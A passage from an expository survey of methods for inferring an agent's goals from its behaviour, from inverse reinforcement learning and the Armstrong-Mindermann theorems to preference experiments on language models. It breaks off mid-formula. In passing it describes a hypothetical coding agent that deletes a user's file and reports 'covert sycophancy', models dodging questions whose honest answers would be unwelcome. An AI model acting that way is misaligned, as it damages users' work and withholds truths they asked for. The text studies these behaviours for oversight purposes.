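Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced optimality with noisy rationality, the assumption that an agent takes better courses of action exponentially more often than worse ones. For a whole path through an environment, they wrote

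P(path) = exp(reward of the path) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all paths add up to 1. They derived the formula from the principle of maximum entropy. Many probability distributions over paths match the average features of the observed behaviour (miles of motorway, say, or number of left turns). The formula picks the most random of them, so that it adds no preference that the data do not call for.

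At a simple fork, this is the logit formula with the noise scale set to 1. The odds of going left are exp(v_L − v_R), so an agent that goes left 70% of the time has a value gap of

v_L − v_R = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

An observer can update after each turn instead of waiting for a stable percentage. Suppose we start with two equally likely hypotheses: left is better by 0.85, or right is better by 0.85. Each left turn multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 7/3, and each right turn divides them by 7/3. After seven left turns and three right turns, the odds are (7/3)^4, or about 30 to 1. After 70 left turns and 30 right turns, they are about 500 trillion to 1. All of that confidence depends on assuming that the right turns are independent slips.

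What we infer from behaviour also depends on what we count as a choice. Suppose the left turn leads to two roads, the right turn leads to one, and all three roads are equally good. Under the formula for whole paths, each road has a probability of one third, so an agent with no preference between the roads goes left two-thirds of the time. Other researchers applied the exponential formula to each turn separately. Under that version, an agent with no preference goes left half the time, so an agent that goes left two-thirds of the time must value the left turn more, by ln 2, or about 0.69.

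Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles. They used a fifth of the trips to estimate what the drivers seemed to dislike, such as hard turns and slow roads, and then predicted the routes of the other trips. For 53.0% of these trips, at least 90% of the predicted route was correct. The figure was 50.4% for the turn-by-turn version and 43.1% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. Noisy rationality was thus a useful assumption for predicting routes. The test can't show that the drivers cared about these features, since a habit of avoiding some street would have improved the predictions just as well.

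### When a bias looks like noise

Noisy rationality treats every departure from the best action as a random slip. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) studies departures that follow a pattern. Its main example is a person walking through a small town to get lunch, either at a vegetarian café or at a branch of a donut chain. The walker discounts the future hyperbolically. In the simplest version, a reward of u that is d steps away counts for u / (1 + d) at the moment of choice. People who discount like this may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

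Suppose lunch at the café is worth 10 and a donut is worth 6. At the start, the café is seven steps away and the donut shop five. The café counts for 10/8 = 1.25 and the donut for 6/6 = 1, so the walker sets out for the café. Four steps later, the donut counts for 6/2 = 3 and the café for 10/4 = 2.5, so the walker stops for a donut. Evans and colleagues call a walker who fails to foresee this switch "naive". A "sophisticated" walker foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

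The researchers then considered three lunches by the same person, who ate donuts twice and went to the café once, by the long route. A model that allowed only for noise inferred that the person preferred donuts and treated the café visit as an error. A model that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. The long route made the difference, because someone who simply likes donuts best has no reason to take a detour to avoid a donut shop. Of 50 people who saw the same three lunches, 54% thought the person preferred the café. This near-even split supports the claim that people do not just count visits, but not the stronger claim that they can work out someone's preference despite a bias.

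More data of the same kind would not correct the noise-only model. If the person kept eating donuts two-thirds of the time, the model would assign more and more probability to the wrong answer, just as the odds at the fork grew with every ten turns.

False beliefs can also make behaviour a poor guide to preferences. In another of the paper's examples, the walker may be heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it is closed, so a route that ends at the café would be poor evidence that the walker likes vegetables. Similarly, a coding agent may value a file as much as its user does but delete it because it wrongly believes there is a backup. An overseer who treats such deletions as noise would underestimate how much the agent values the file and miss that correcting the belief would end the deletions.

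### Randomness that training produces

Training can also make an agent's choices random in a way that carries information about its reward. Developers often start with a reference model, which has learned to imitate text, and train it further to produce outputs that earn a high reward. So that the model does not drift into odd text that happens to score well, they subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model. In any one situation, training then looks for the policy π that maximises

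Σ_a π(a) r(a) − β Σ_a π(a) ln(π(a) / π_ref(a))

where r(a) is the reward for output a, π_ref(a) is the probability that the reference model gives it, and β is the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise.

We can find the best policy by defining

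π*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(r(a) / β) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(a) = β ln(π*(a) / π_ref(a)) + β ln Z. If we put this into the expression above, the terms with π_ref cancel, which leaves

β ln Z − β Σ_a π(a) ln(π(a) / π*(a))

The first term does not depend on π. The sum is a divergence from π*, so the whole expression is largest when π equals π*. The ideal result of training is therefore a stochastic policy that multiplies each output's old probability by exp(r/β). If the reference model gave every output the same probability, this would be ordinary noisy rationality.

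For two actions, left and right, the reward gap follows from the change in the odds:

r(L) − r(R) = β [ln(odds of L after training) − ln(odds of L before training)]

An observer who ignores the reference model can get this badly wrong. The table shows three agents that all go left 70% of the time after training, so all three seem to have the same value gap of 0.85. The last column shows the result of retraining each agent from its original reference model with the same rewards but half the penalty.

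| Left before training | Left after training | Reward gap in favour of left | Left with half the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 0.85β | 84% |
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 70% |
| 90% | 70% | −1.35β | 38% |

Training rewarded the first agent for going left. The second goes left only because its reference model already did. The third received more reward for going right, but it still tends to go left because training only partly overcame its reference model's tendency. The coding agent that keeps a file in 92 of 100 runs could be like the third agent. If its reference model kept the file in 98% of runs, the odds of keeping it have fallen from 49:1 to 11.5:1, and something in the training rewarded deletion.

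The 70% is enough to predict the next choice. Recovering the reward gap requires access to the reference model and knowledge of β, which outsiders rarely have. It also requires that training came close to its optimum, and real training often stops well short of it.

### Planners, rewards and the Armstrong-Mindermann theorems

Each of these methods assumes something about how the agent turns its goal into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without any such assumption. They define a planner p as a function that turns a reward function R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all the agent's rationality, biases and blunders. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy if p(R) equals that policy.

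They make the observer's task as easy as possible by assuming that the observer knows the environment and the entire policy, and can predict every action. Any remaining uncertainty is therefore not due to a lack of data. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and policies are deterministic, so the agent always takes the same action in the same situation.

They prove in Theorem 1 that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is some planner p with p(R) = π. The proof takes one line, because p can be the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. Observation alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. They also prove in the same theorem that for any planner that can produce π, some reward function makes it do so.

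Most of these pairs are absurd, and one would hope to discard them for that reason. The agent from the hidden-condition case, for example, keeps a file while the disk has space and deletes it when the disk is nearly full. The following pairs all produce exactly this behaviour. The middle three are the "degenerate" pairs in Armstrong and Mindermann's Lemma 6.

| Pair | What the agent wants | How it acts |
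|---|---|---|
| Sensible: (p, R) | To keep the file but, above all, to have free space | Does what serves these aims best |
| Indifferent: (p_π, 0) | Nothing, since every reward is zero | Follows π regardless of reward |
| Greedy: (p_g, R_π) | To do whatever π prescribes, for a reward of 1 each time | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy: (−p_g, −R_π) | To avoid whatever π prescribes, at −1 each time | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
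| Reversed: (−p, −R) | To lose the file and, above all, to fill the disk | Does what serves these aims worst |

The reversed pair produces the same behaviour because Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner p by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Applying −p to −R therefore gives p(R), since the two minus signs cancel. So an agent that competently pursues a goal behaves like one that pursues the opposite goal with perfect incompetence.

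The pairs predict the same behaviour as long as the agent stays as it is, but different behaviour if somebody improves its planning. With better planning, the sensible agent might find new ways to free up space, while the reversed agent would start to fill the disk. An overseer needs to know which pair is correct to judge whether it is safe to give an agent better tools.

The ambiguity also creates a risk for anyone who acts on the inferred goal, such as an assistant program that tries to learn what its user wants. Regret is the difference between the value the assistant's policy achieves and the most any policy could have achieved. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017, in a closely related setting, that for every policy there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the worst regret possible. The half comes from comparing a reward function R with its negative,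 −R. If V_R(π) is the total reward that policy π collects under R, its regret is max V_R − V_R(π) under R and V_R(π) − min V_R under −R. These add up to max V_R − min V_R, so at least one of them is half of that or more. When R is the reward function with the largest gap between the best and worst policies, that gap is the worst regret possible. Since behaviour rules out neither R nor −R, the assistant can't exclude a regret of at least half that size.

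### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Results like Theorem 1 are common in machine learning, and the usual response is to apply Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that this does not work here. They measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

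Every compatible pair contains the policy, because a program that describes p and R needs only one more short instruction, "apply p to R", to produce π. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than π itself. A program that describes π also needs only a few more instructions to produce the indifferent, greedy or anti-greedy pair. For the greedy pair, it sets the reward to 1 wherever the action matches π and adds a search for the highest reward. So all three pairs are at most a small constant more complex than the simplest possible explanation. The reversed pair has only two more minus signs than the sensible one, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite.

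The sensible pair is probably more complex than the degenerate ones because it has to separate what the agent wants from what it gets wrong. For people, that takes a great deal of detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods (an effect called anchoring), and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of human preferences would have to specify such differences. It would also have to include many judgements about what counts as a mistake, and cultures and even individuals disagree about these. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of their argument is a conjecture. The measure of complexity also depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible pair is a single character. They assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as negation and searching for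 a maximum are short.

The argument assumes deterministic policies, but the authors note that these include pseudorandom ones, since the description of the situation can include the agent's history or the state of its random number generator. The core of the argument also holds for truly random choices. One planner could ignore its reward and keep the file with a probability of 92%. Another could take each action with a probability proportional to its reward, and would behave the same way if the rewards were 0.92 for keeping the file and 0.08 for not keeping it. The frequencies therefore constrain the planner and the reward function together, but not either one alone.

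### What an observer has to add

People guess each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. They call these normative assumptions, because they include beliefs about what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which goals are plausible. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. In terms of probability, the likelihood of a policy given a reward function is an average over planners,

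P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p)

and it has no value until the observer decides how likely each planner is.

Partial knowledge of the planner can be enough to narrow down the goal. The model of Evans and colleagues allowed that the walker might discount hyperbolically, hold false beliefs or make random slips, without specifying how much of each. Those assumptions were enough to make the café a plausible favourite. They would also have excluded the reversed pair, because perfect incompetence was not among the biases the model allowed. The inference may still go wrong if the model omits the bias that actually affected the behaviour.

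Rohin Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the biases instead of listing them. They trained a neural network to imitate the planner of a simulated agent in small grid worlds, either by using tasks with known rewards or by starting the network close to rational behaviour. Learning the planner could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong planner, but the network only approximated the planner, and the resulting errors outweighed the gain. The tasks with known rewards are still a good model for an overseer, who can give an AI agent jobs with an unambiguous aim and record how it goes wrong. This reveals something about the agent's planner that may carry over to jobs where the aim is in doubt, but only if the agent plans the same way in both. Evidence from inside the model offers another way round the theorems, which concern only behaviour.

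Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate asked how wrong an assumption about the planner can be before the inference fails, first in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and then in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). For several popular models of behaviour, the later paper works out exactly how much about the reward function remains ambiguous and which errors in the model are harmless. In the examples above, assuming a noise scale of 1 for the agent at the fork when the true scale is 2 halves our estimate of the value gap, but we still infer correctly that the agent prefers left. Mistaking hyperbolic discounting for noise may reverse the preference we infer. Skalse and Abate do not expect anyone to eliminate ambiguity and misspecification completely, except possibly in very narrow domains.

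### Any behaviour maximises something

In a 2018 essay, Rohin Shah made a related objection to the idea that a sufficiently rational agent must be pursuing goals. Any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can depend on the whole history of the world. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to every history in which it twitches exactly as it does and 0 to all others. We can construct such a function in the same way for a record of 92 kept files and 8 deletions in a particular order. Since every agent maximises some utility function in this sense, knowing that an agent does so doesn't help us predict what it will do next.

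This is the same as the greedy pair, but with histories instead of single actions. The consistency tests of choice theory still work because they restrict what utility may depend on. If a basket's utility could change with the date, no shopper would fail GARP.

One constructive reply is to ask how much a goal helps to predict behaviour. In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of the "intentional stance", we are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. Assuming that a chess computer has the goal of winning helps us predict its next move without knowing anything about its circuits. The twitching robot's utility function is useless for prediction because we have to know every twitch before we can write the function down.

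In 2018, Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg turned the idea into a calculation that compares two explanations of a system's behaviour. In one, the system is a "device" that maps inputs to outputs. In the other, it is an "agent" that mostly takes the best action for some utility function and sometimes acts at random. Simpler utility functions start with a higher probability, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent. Unlike the appeal to simplicity that Armstrong and Mindermann rejected, this method fixes the planner in advance. That rules out the anti-greedy and reversed pairs, but it is itself a normative assumption. A utility function that merely lists the behaviour gains no advantage, because it is about as complex as the corresponding device.

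### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use the intentional stance to define a score, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Given a candidate utility function U, they consider a family of noisily rational policies π_α, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(α Q). Here α is the sharpness of choice, the inverse of the noise scale. In a task with a single step, Q is the expected utility of the action. In a longer task, Q also counts what follows if the agent continues with π_α: the expected utility of the later steps, plus 1/α times the expected entropy (a measure of randomness) of the later choices. With this extra term, π_α is the most random policy that achieves its level of expected utility. The score is

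MEG_U(π) = max_α E_π [ Σ_t ( ln π_α(a_t | s_t) − ln(1/n_t) ) ]

where a_t is the action the agent takes at step t, s_t is its situation, n_t is the number of actions available, and E_π is the average over the agent's actual behaviour. The first logarithm measures how well the goal predicts the action, and the second how well a uniform guess does. The score is thus the advantage of the best prediction that U can provide over blind guessing.

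An agent that acts uniformly at random scores zero whatever the goal. The maximum can't be below zero, because the policy π_α is a uniform guess at α = 0. It can't be above zero either, because no prediction of a uniformly random choice beats a uniform guess on average.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse is in the middle of a corridor, and cheese is equally likely to be at either end. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. The best fit is α = ln 2, because this gives a predicted probability of 2 / (2 + 1/2) = 0.8. The average log-probability of this prediction is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for a 50/50 guess, so the score is 0.19. The table gives other cases calculated with the same formula.

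| Behaviour | Candidate goal | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time | Cheese | 0.19 |
| Mouse always goes to the cheese | Cheese | 0.69 |
| Mouse picks a side at random | Cheese | 0 |
| Mouse always goes left | Cheese | 0 |
| Coding agent keeps the file in 92% of runs | Keeping the file | 0.41 |
| Same agent, which deletes only when the disk is nearly full | Free space first, then the file | 0.69 |

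The mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but wanting cheese does not help explain its movements. The coding agent appears to keep files fairly reliably, but once the tester records the state of the disk, a goal that takes the disk into account predicts every run. MacDermott and colleagues likewise warn that the score can be misleadingly low if nobody thinks to measure the variable that the agent's goal depends on.

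The opposite error brings back the triviality objection, because every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the goal may refer to the agent's own actions. The authors therefore advise measuring goals over outcomes, such as positions in a maze, and consider it uninformative to score a language model on the text it outputs. The reversed pair also remains a minor problem because α may be negative. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, although the sign of α distinguishes them. The measure also fails to detect deliberate randomness, so a goalkeeper who does best by diving left and right equally often would score zero.

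In experiments with a small simulated agent that had to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff, the score fell towards zero as the researchers made more of the agent's moves random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area, even though the agent still behaved optimally, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of purpose. To compute the score, researchers must be able to run different policies in the environment, so a log of past behaviour is not enough, and complicated environments may require too much computation. The score covers only the situations that the agent actually visits, so two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if an early choice leads them to different places.

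### Tests on language models

A low score on such a measure may mean that the agent lacks skill, not that it lacks the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (full-ability performance − random performance)

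Suppose choosing at random produces a tower of 15 cm on average, and full use of the model's abilities would produce one of 17 cm. If the model builds a tower of 16.5 cm, its score is 0.75.

The researchers gave eight models, all since superseded, tasks with up to five simulated blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks and could measure each block any number of times, with a random error of about 10% per measurement. To estimate how well a model would perform if it used its full ability, the researchers tested each skill separately, for example by asking only for the height of one block, and then simulated a model that applied these skills in the larger task. Most models scored below 1, the score for matching this estimate. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini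 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more.

The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model. Telling one model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level of its full ability. A low score does not show what the model was doing instead. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish quickly. A model that stops measuring early could therefore be consistently pursuing both the task and a quick finish, rather than lapsing in its pursuit of the task.

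In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the errors by having OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B move through mazes one step at a time towards a goal square. Its moves became less accurate and more variable in larger and denser mazes, but rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference. We would expect both results from an agent that pursues the goal with limited skill.

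The researchers then put a key in the maze that opened nothing. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. An observer who assumed noisy rationality would have treated those moves as random slips. Only about 3% of moves were non-optimal, though, and some of those would have gone towards the key by chance. When the maze offered two equally short routes, one with a key on it, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys are worth having. If so, collecting keys would be a habit from the reference model that an observer could mistake for a goal.

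Behaviour alone can't establish this explanation, because a false belief about the maze could also produce regular errors. Alexis Bellot and colleagues proved in 2025 that differences between an agent's picture of its environment and the real one limit what anyone can infer about its goals from its behaviour. Arghal and colleagues checked for such differences in the ordinary mazes by decoding a rough map from the model's internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were correct on that map.

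## Choice experiments on language models

Since 2023, researchers have run increasingly large choice experiments on language models. A tester gives a model two options, or a budget to divide, and checks whether a single set of values explains all of its answers. Because each decision is short, the tester needs fewer assumptions about how the model plans. But other patterns can still look like a preference, most often a tendency to pick whichever option comes first.

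### The first experiments

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* tested GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on 25 budget decisions in each of four domains: risk, time, social preferences and food. Andrews reports that the model's average efficiency index, which measures how closely choices fit a single utility function, was above 0.997 in every domain. Human subjects in comparable experiments scored lower.

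Andrews accepts that the tests were powerful enough for the study's purposes, but points out that each involved only two goods and fairly few budgets. A model can also get a perfect score by following a simple rule of thumb. It never violates GARP, the consistency condition behind the index, if it always spends half its money on each good, or if it always spends everything on the first good listed and that good is always the same. A score near 1 is therefore good evidence against erratic choice, but weak evidence that the model weighed one good against the other.

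In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked about states of the world instead. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and had 23 models choose between two at a time by answering "A" or "B". There were too many possible pairs (124,750) to ask about them all, so they started with a random selection and then concentrated on pairs whose outcomes seemed close in value or had rarely come up. They fitted a version of Thurstone's model that gives each outcome its own average value and variance.

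The fitted values predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The share of cycles fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting in a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted value more than 60% of the time.

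Mazeika and colleagues then used linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. The probes predicted each outcome's fitted value from the activations produced when the model read only that outcome's description. In the largest models, these predictions accounted for the choices almost as well as the fitted values did. This suggests that information about an outcome's rank is present even when the model reads about that outcome alone, but it does not show that the model uses this information when it chooses.

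The study's most disturbing result is that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life. This figure comes from curves that the researchers fitted to choices between different numbers of lives. For each country X they estimated

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X

where N is the number of lives. If two countries have the same slope a, the exchange rate between them is exp(gap in b / a). A gap of 2.3a gives a rate of 10 to 1, and a gap half that size gives about 3 to 1. The order of the countries is thus more reliable than the ratio, because a moderate error in the fitted values has a large effect on the ratio. Mazeika and colleagues also describe their main method as measuring stated preferences, since nothing happened as a result of the answers.

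### Separating an option from its position

Language models often favour an option because of its place in the list, a tendency known as position bias. Suppose a tester repeatedly offers three coding agents a choice between fixing a bug and writing documentation. When the bug is option A, at the top of the list, all three choose it 80% of the time. The tester then swaps the two jobs:

| Agent | Picks the bug when it is first | Picks the bug when it is second | Value gap d | Position bias α |
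|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes fixing bugs | 80% | 80% | 1.39 | 0 |
| Likes the first slot | 80% | 20% | 0 | 1.39 |
| Likes both | 80% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

To get the last two columns, we add a term α to the logit model for whichever option comes first:

ln(P(first) / P(second)) = v_first − v_second + α

Here v_first and v_second are the values of the two options, and d is the value of fixing the bug minus the value of writing documentation. The log-odds of choosing the first option are d + α when the bug is listed first and −d + α when the documentation is. Swapping the order reverses the sign of d but leaves α, the preference for the first slot, unchanged, so half the difference between the two log-odds is d and half their sum is α. For the third agent, the log-odds are ln(80/20) = 1.39 in one order and ln(50/50) = 0 in the other, so d and α are both 0.69.

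In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) fitted this equation to hundreds of choices at once. In one experiment, a model made 900 choices, each between two of 200 questions, with the order randomised. The researchers then looked for the 200 values (one per question) and the single α that made those choices most probable. They added a small penalty on large values so that a question that won every comparison would not get an infinite score. They multiplied the results by 400/ln 10, or about 174, to put them on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

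The biases were often large. Llama 3.3 70B had an α of 964 points when choosing between work tasks, which means odds of 257 to 1 in favour of the first of two equally attractive tasks. A model's bias could also change direction between questions and work tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second question by 284 points but the first work task by 196. Models that reasoned before answering had smaller biases, averaging 94 points on questions and 101 on work tasks, compared with 230 and 417 for the others.

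The correction assumes that α is the same for every pair in an experiment, which is not certain given how much α varied between experiments. Also, when the bias is very strong, almost all the evidence about the model's ranking comes from a few unusual answers. At odds of 257 to 1, the model would choose the second of two equally attractive tasks about 3 times in 720 trials.

Mazeika and colleagues dealt with position bias by asking each question in both orders and averaging the results. Averaging correctly makes the second agent in the table look indifferent, but it also makes real preferences look weaker when the bias is strong. An agent with a value gap of 1 would choose the better option 73% of the time without any bias. With an α of 3, it would choose that option 98% of the time in one order and 12% in the other, for an average of 55%.

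### Choosing between portfolios

Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between pairs of investments, each described by an expected return (2% to 18%) and a standard deviation, a measure of risk (10% to 55%). The prompt ended with "I choose Option", and the model's next token was its choice. For the seven open-weight models, they read the logits of "A" and "B" directly. For the five closed models, they mostly estimated the probabilities from repeated samples. They showed each pair in both orders and took half the difference in the log-odds, as in the example above. Because "A" was always first, this correction cannot distinguish a bias toward the first slot from a bias toward the letter. However, replacing the letters with random tokens made no meaningful difference.

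They tested six consistency conditions, scoring each from 0 to 1:

| Condition | What it requires | Scores across the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model's answer is one of the listed labels | 0.758 to 1 |
| Monotonicity | An investment with a higher return and lower risk is more likely to win | 1 for all |
| Continuity | As an investment gradually changes from worse than another to better, the model passes through indifference | 1 for all |
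| Transitivity | Choices from separate pairs do not form a cycle | 0.857 to 1 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical investments are equally likely to win | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Independence | Adding a clearly worse third investment does not change the odds between the first two | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The eleven models other than Claude 4.5 Haiku scored at least 0.957 on transitivity, so they ranked investments consistently by return and risk. The models did much worse on independence, which tests whether adding an irrelevant option affects the choice between the others. Both Claude models scored about 0.5, which corresponds to a threefold change in the odds of choosing one investment over another when a third, worse than either, is added.

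Buchanan and Foster argue that failures of reflexivity do no economic harm, because an investor who chooses between identical portfolios gets the same one either way. But position could still affect choices between portfolios that are merely similar. Gemma 4's reflexivity score rounds to zero, which implies an average gap of more than 8 logits between the labels of identical investments. An extra percentage point of expected return shifted the same model's choice by at most about 1.5 logits. If the position effect were equally strong for different investments, it would outweigh five percentage points of return. The perfect monotonicity scores do not rule this out, because the researchers calculated them after removing the effect of position.

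To measure attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster assumed that each investment has the value

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is its expected return and σ its standard deviation, both in percent. A positive β means that the model dislikes risk. The logit gap between two investments is then κ times the difference in V, where κ measures how strongly the model's choices respond to value. Every model had a positive β, but the estimates ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011. Suppose one investment has an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and another has 12% and 35%. The formula implies that Qwen 3 (8B) would choose the riskier one 59% of the time and Ministral 3 only 35% of the time. Results this close to even could easily be mistaken for noise, yet they reflect steady and opposite rankings.

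Buchanan and Foster checked their method on models whose preferences they had set. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B (trained it further) until its logit gaps matched those of an investor with a chosen β, and then estimated β from menus left out of the training. A target of 0.0001 gave an estimate of 0.000087, and a target of 0.0045 gave 0.00456. They state that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but the standard errors they report put both slightly outside. The differences between the targets and the estimates are too small to matter in practice. The check shows that the method can recover a preference that has the assumed form. It is weaker evidence that an ordinary model's preferences have that form, because the fine-tuning trained the logits to fit the same formula.

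### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang and colleagues required each model to carry out the task it chose. They tested 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in three experiments. In the first, the model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. In the second, it chose which of two questions to answer, mostly real ones from Quora. In the third, it chose among professional tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark based on 44 occupations.

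In the first experiment, each model made 900 choices between a short version of a task and a longer version with twice as many items. Three tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). A model that preferred short answers would choose the short version of every task, so the researchers compared tedious and creative tasks that required the same amount of text. Most models chose the short version more often when the task was tedious. This difference increased with general capability, with a correlation of 0.83 among the nine models that always reasoned before answering and 0.58 among the nine that did not, although the second figure could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

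The models may have been avoiding mistakes rather than boredom. A model can get a long list of conversions wrong, whereas a metaphor has no single correct answer. A model that chose the shorter list because it was more likely to complete it correctly would show the same pattern. One would expect this motive to weaken as models become more accurate, but the aversion grew. However, more capable models may also be better at anticipating their own mistakes.

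In the second experiment, nearly every model's top choices were the 20 questions that the researchers had designed to elicit what models write when they can choose any topic. Models also favoured explaining concepts and avoided product recommendations and ethical judgements. The most and least popular categories were typically over 600 points apart, which means that a model would choose the more popular one 97% of the time.

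The researchers then examined 15 features of the questions, including how likely the person asking was to find an honest answer unwelcome. A high rating on this feature lowered a question's score by 310 points, so it would be chosen in only about 14% of comparisons with an otherwise identical question at the reference level. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids displeasing people by not answering. The effect was strong across all 20 models, but its cause is less clear. Each model rated the questions itself, so something else that made a question unattractive may also have influenced its rating. When the researchers instead used the most common rating across all the models, the effects of the features were broadly similar (a correlation of 0.64), but they differed most for unwelcome truths and sexually explicit questions. Wang and colleagues take this as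 further evidence of aversion, since a model avoided questions that it had rated as uncomfortable even when other models disagreed.

### Coherence and capability

Like Mazeika and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found that more capable models produced fewer cycles and had stronger preferences. On the questions, capability correlated at −0.67 with the share of cycles and at 0.51 with the strength of preference.

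These two results are linked, because stronger preferences produce fewer cycles even if the ranking stays the same. Suppose a model gives A, B and C the values 2, 1 and 0, and chooses according to the logit formula. Its values are transitive, but if it chooses once from each pair, the three choices will form a cycle 13% of the time. If we triple the values, the figure falls to less than 0.5%. Fewer cycles may therefore mean only that larger models choose more decisively.

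Position bias also creates cycles. If a model always picks the first option and the tester randomises the order, its choices between the options are effectively random. Wang and colleagues counted cycles without correcting for position. When they left out the models with strong biases, the correlation for questions weakened only slightly, to −0.60, but for professional tasks it was −0.25, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with 13 models. They prefer the results for all models because a preference that depends on position is incoherent whatever its cause. That is reasonable for a measure of coherence, but an overseer can predict and correct a habit of picking the first option much more easily than a ranking that keeps changing.

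### Does doing the task reveal a preference?

Wang and colleagues call their results revealed preferences because the models had to act on their choices. They compare the design to economic experiments in which participants receive what they choose. Those participants have a reason to answer truthfully, because anyone who misstates their preference receives the option they like less.

The comparison is imperfect, because a language model has nothing obvious to lose. It has no other use for its time, and it does not carry fatigue into the next conversation. For professional tasks, the researchers cut the answer off after 300 tokens to save money. They point out that this could not have affected the choice, since the model did not know about the limit. Likewise, a model that answers without first reasoning computes the probabilities of "A" and "B" before it has done any work, so only the instruction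 to do the work, not the work itself, can influence its choice. A tester could measure this influence by offering the same pairs with and without the instruction.

The design still has advantages over a hypothetical question. The model acts after choosing, so a tester can check whether it does what it chose. The instruction may also matter a great deal if training rewarded some kinds of work more than others, since the model could have learned to choose tasks that it tends to do well. And if a preference is just a disposition to choose one thing over another, as Wang and colleagues define it, the model does not have to give anything up to show one. But when neither option requires a sacrifice, the choice shows only which one the model prefers, not how much accuracy it would sacrifice or whether it would disobey an instruction to get it.

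### Separating costs from beliefs

A choice under uncertainty depends on what the model believes as well as what it wants. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately in medical decisions about heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying infants. The researchers asked four models for the probability that a patient had the condition. In a separate prompt, they asked each model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

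They assumed that the model assigns a cost to each false positive (c_FP), each false negative (c_FN) and each deferral (c_defer). The expected costs of the three actions are then

Diagnose: (1 − p) c_FP

Rule out: p c_FN

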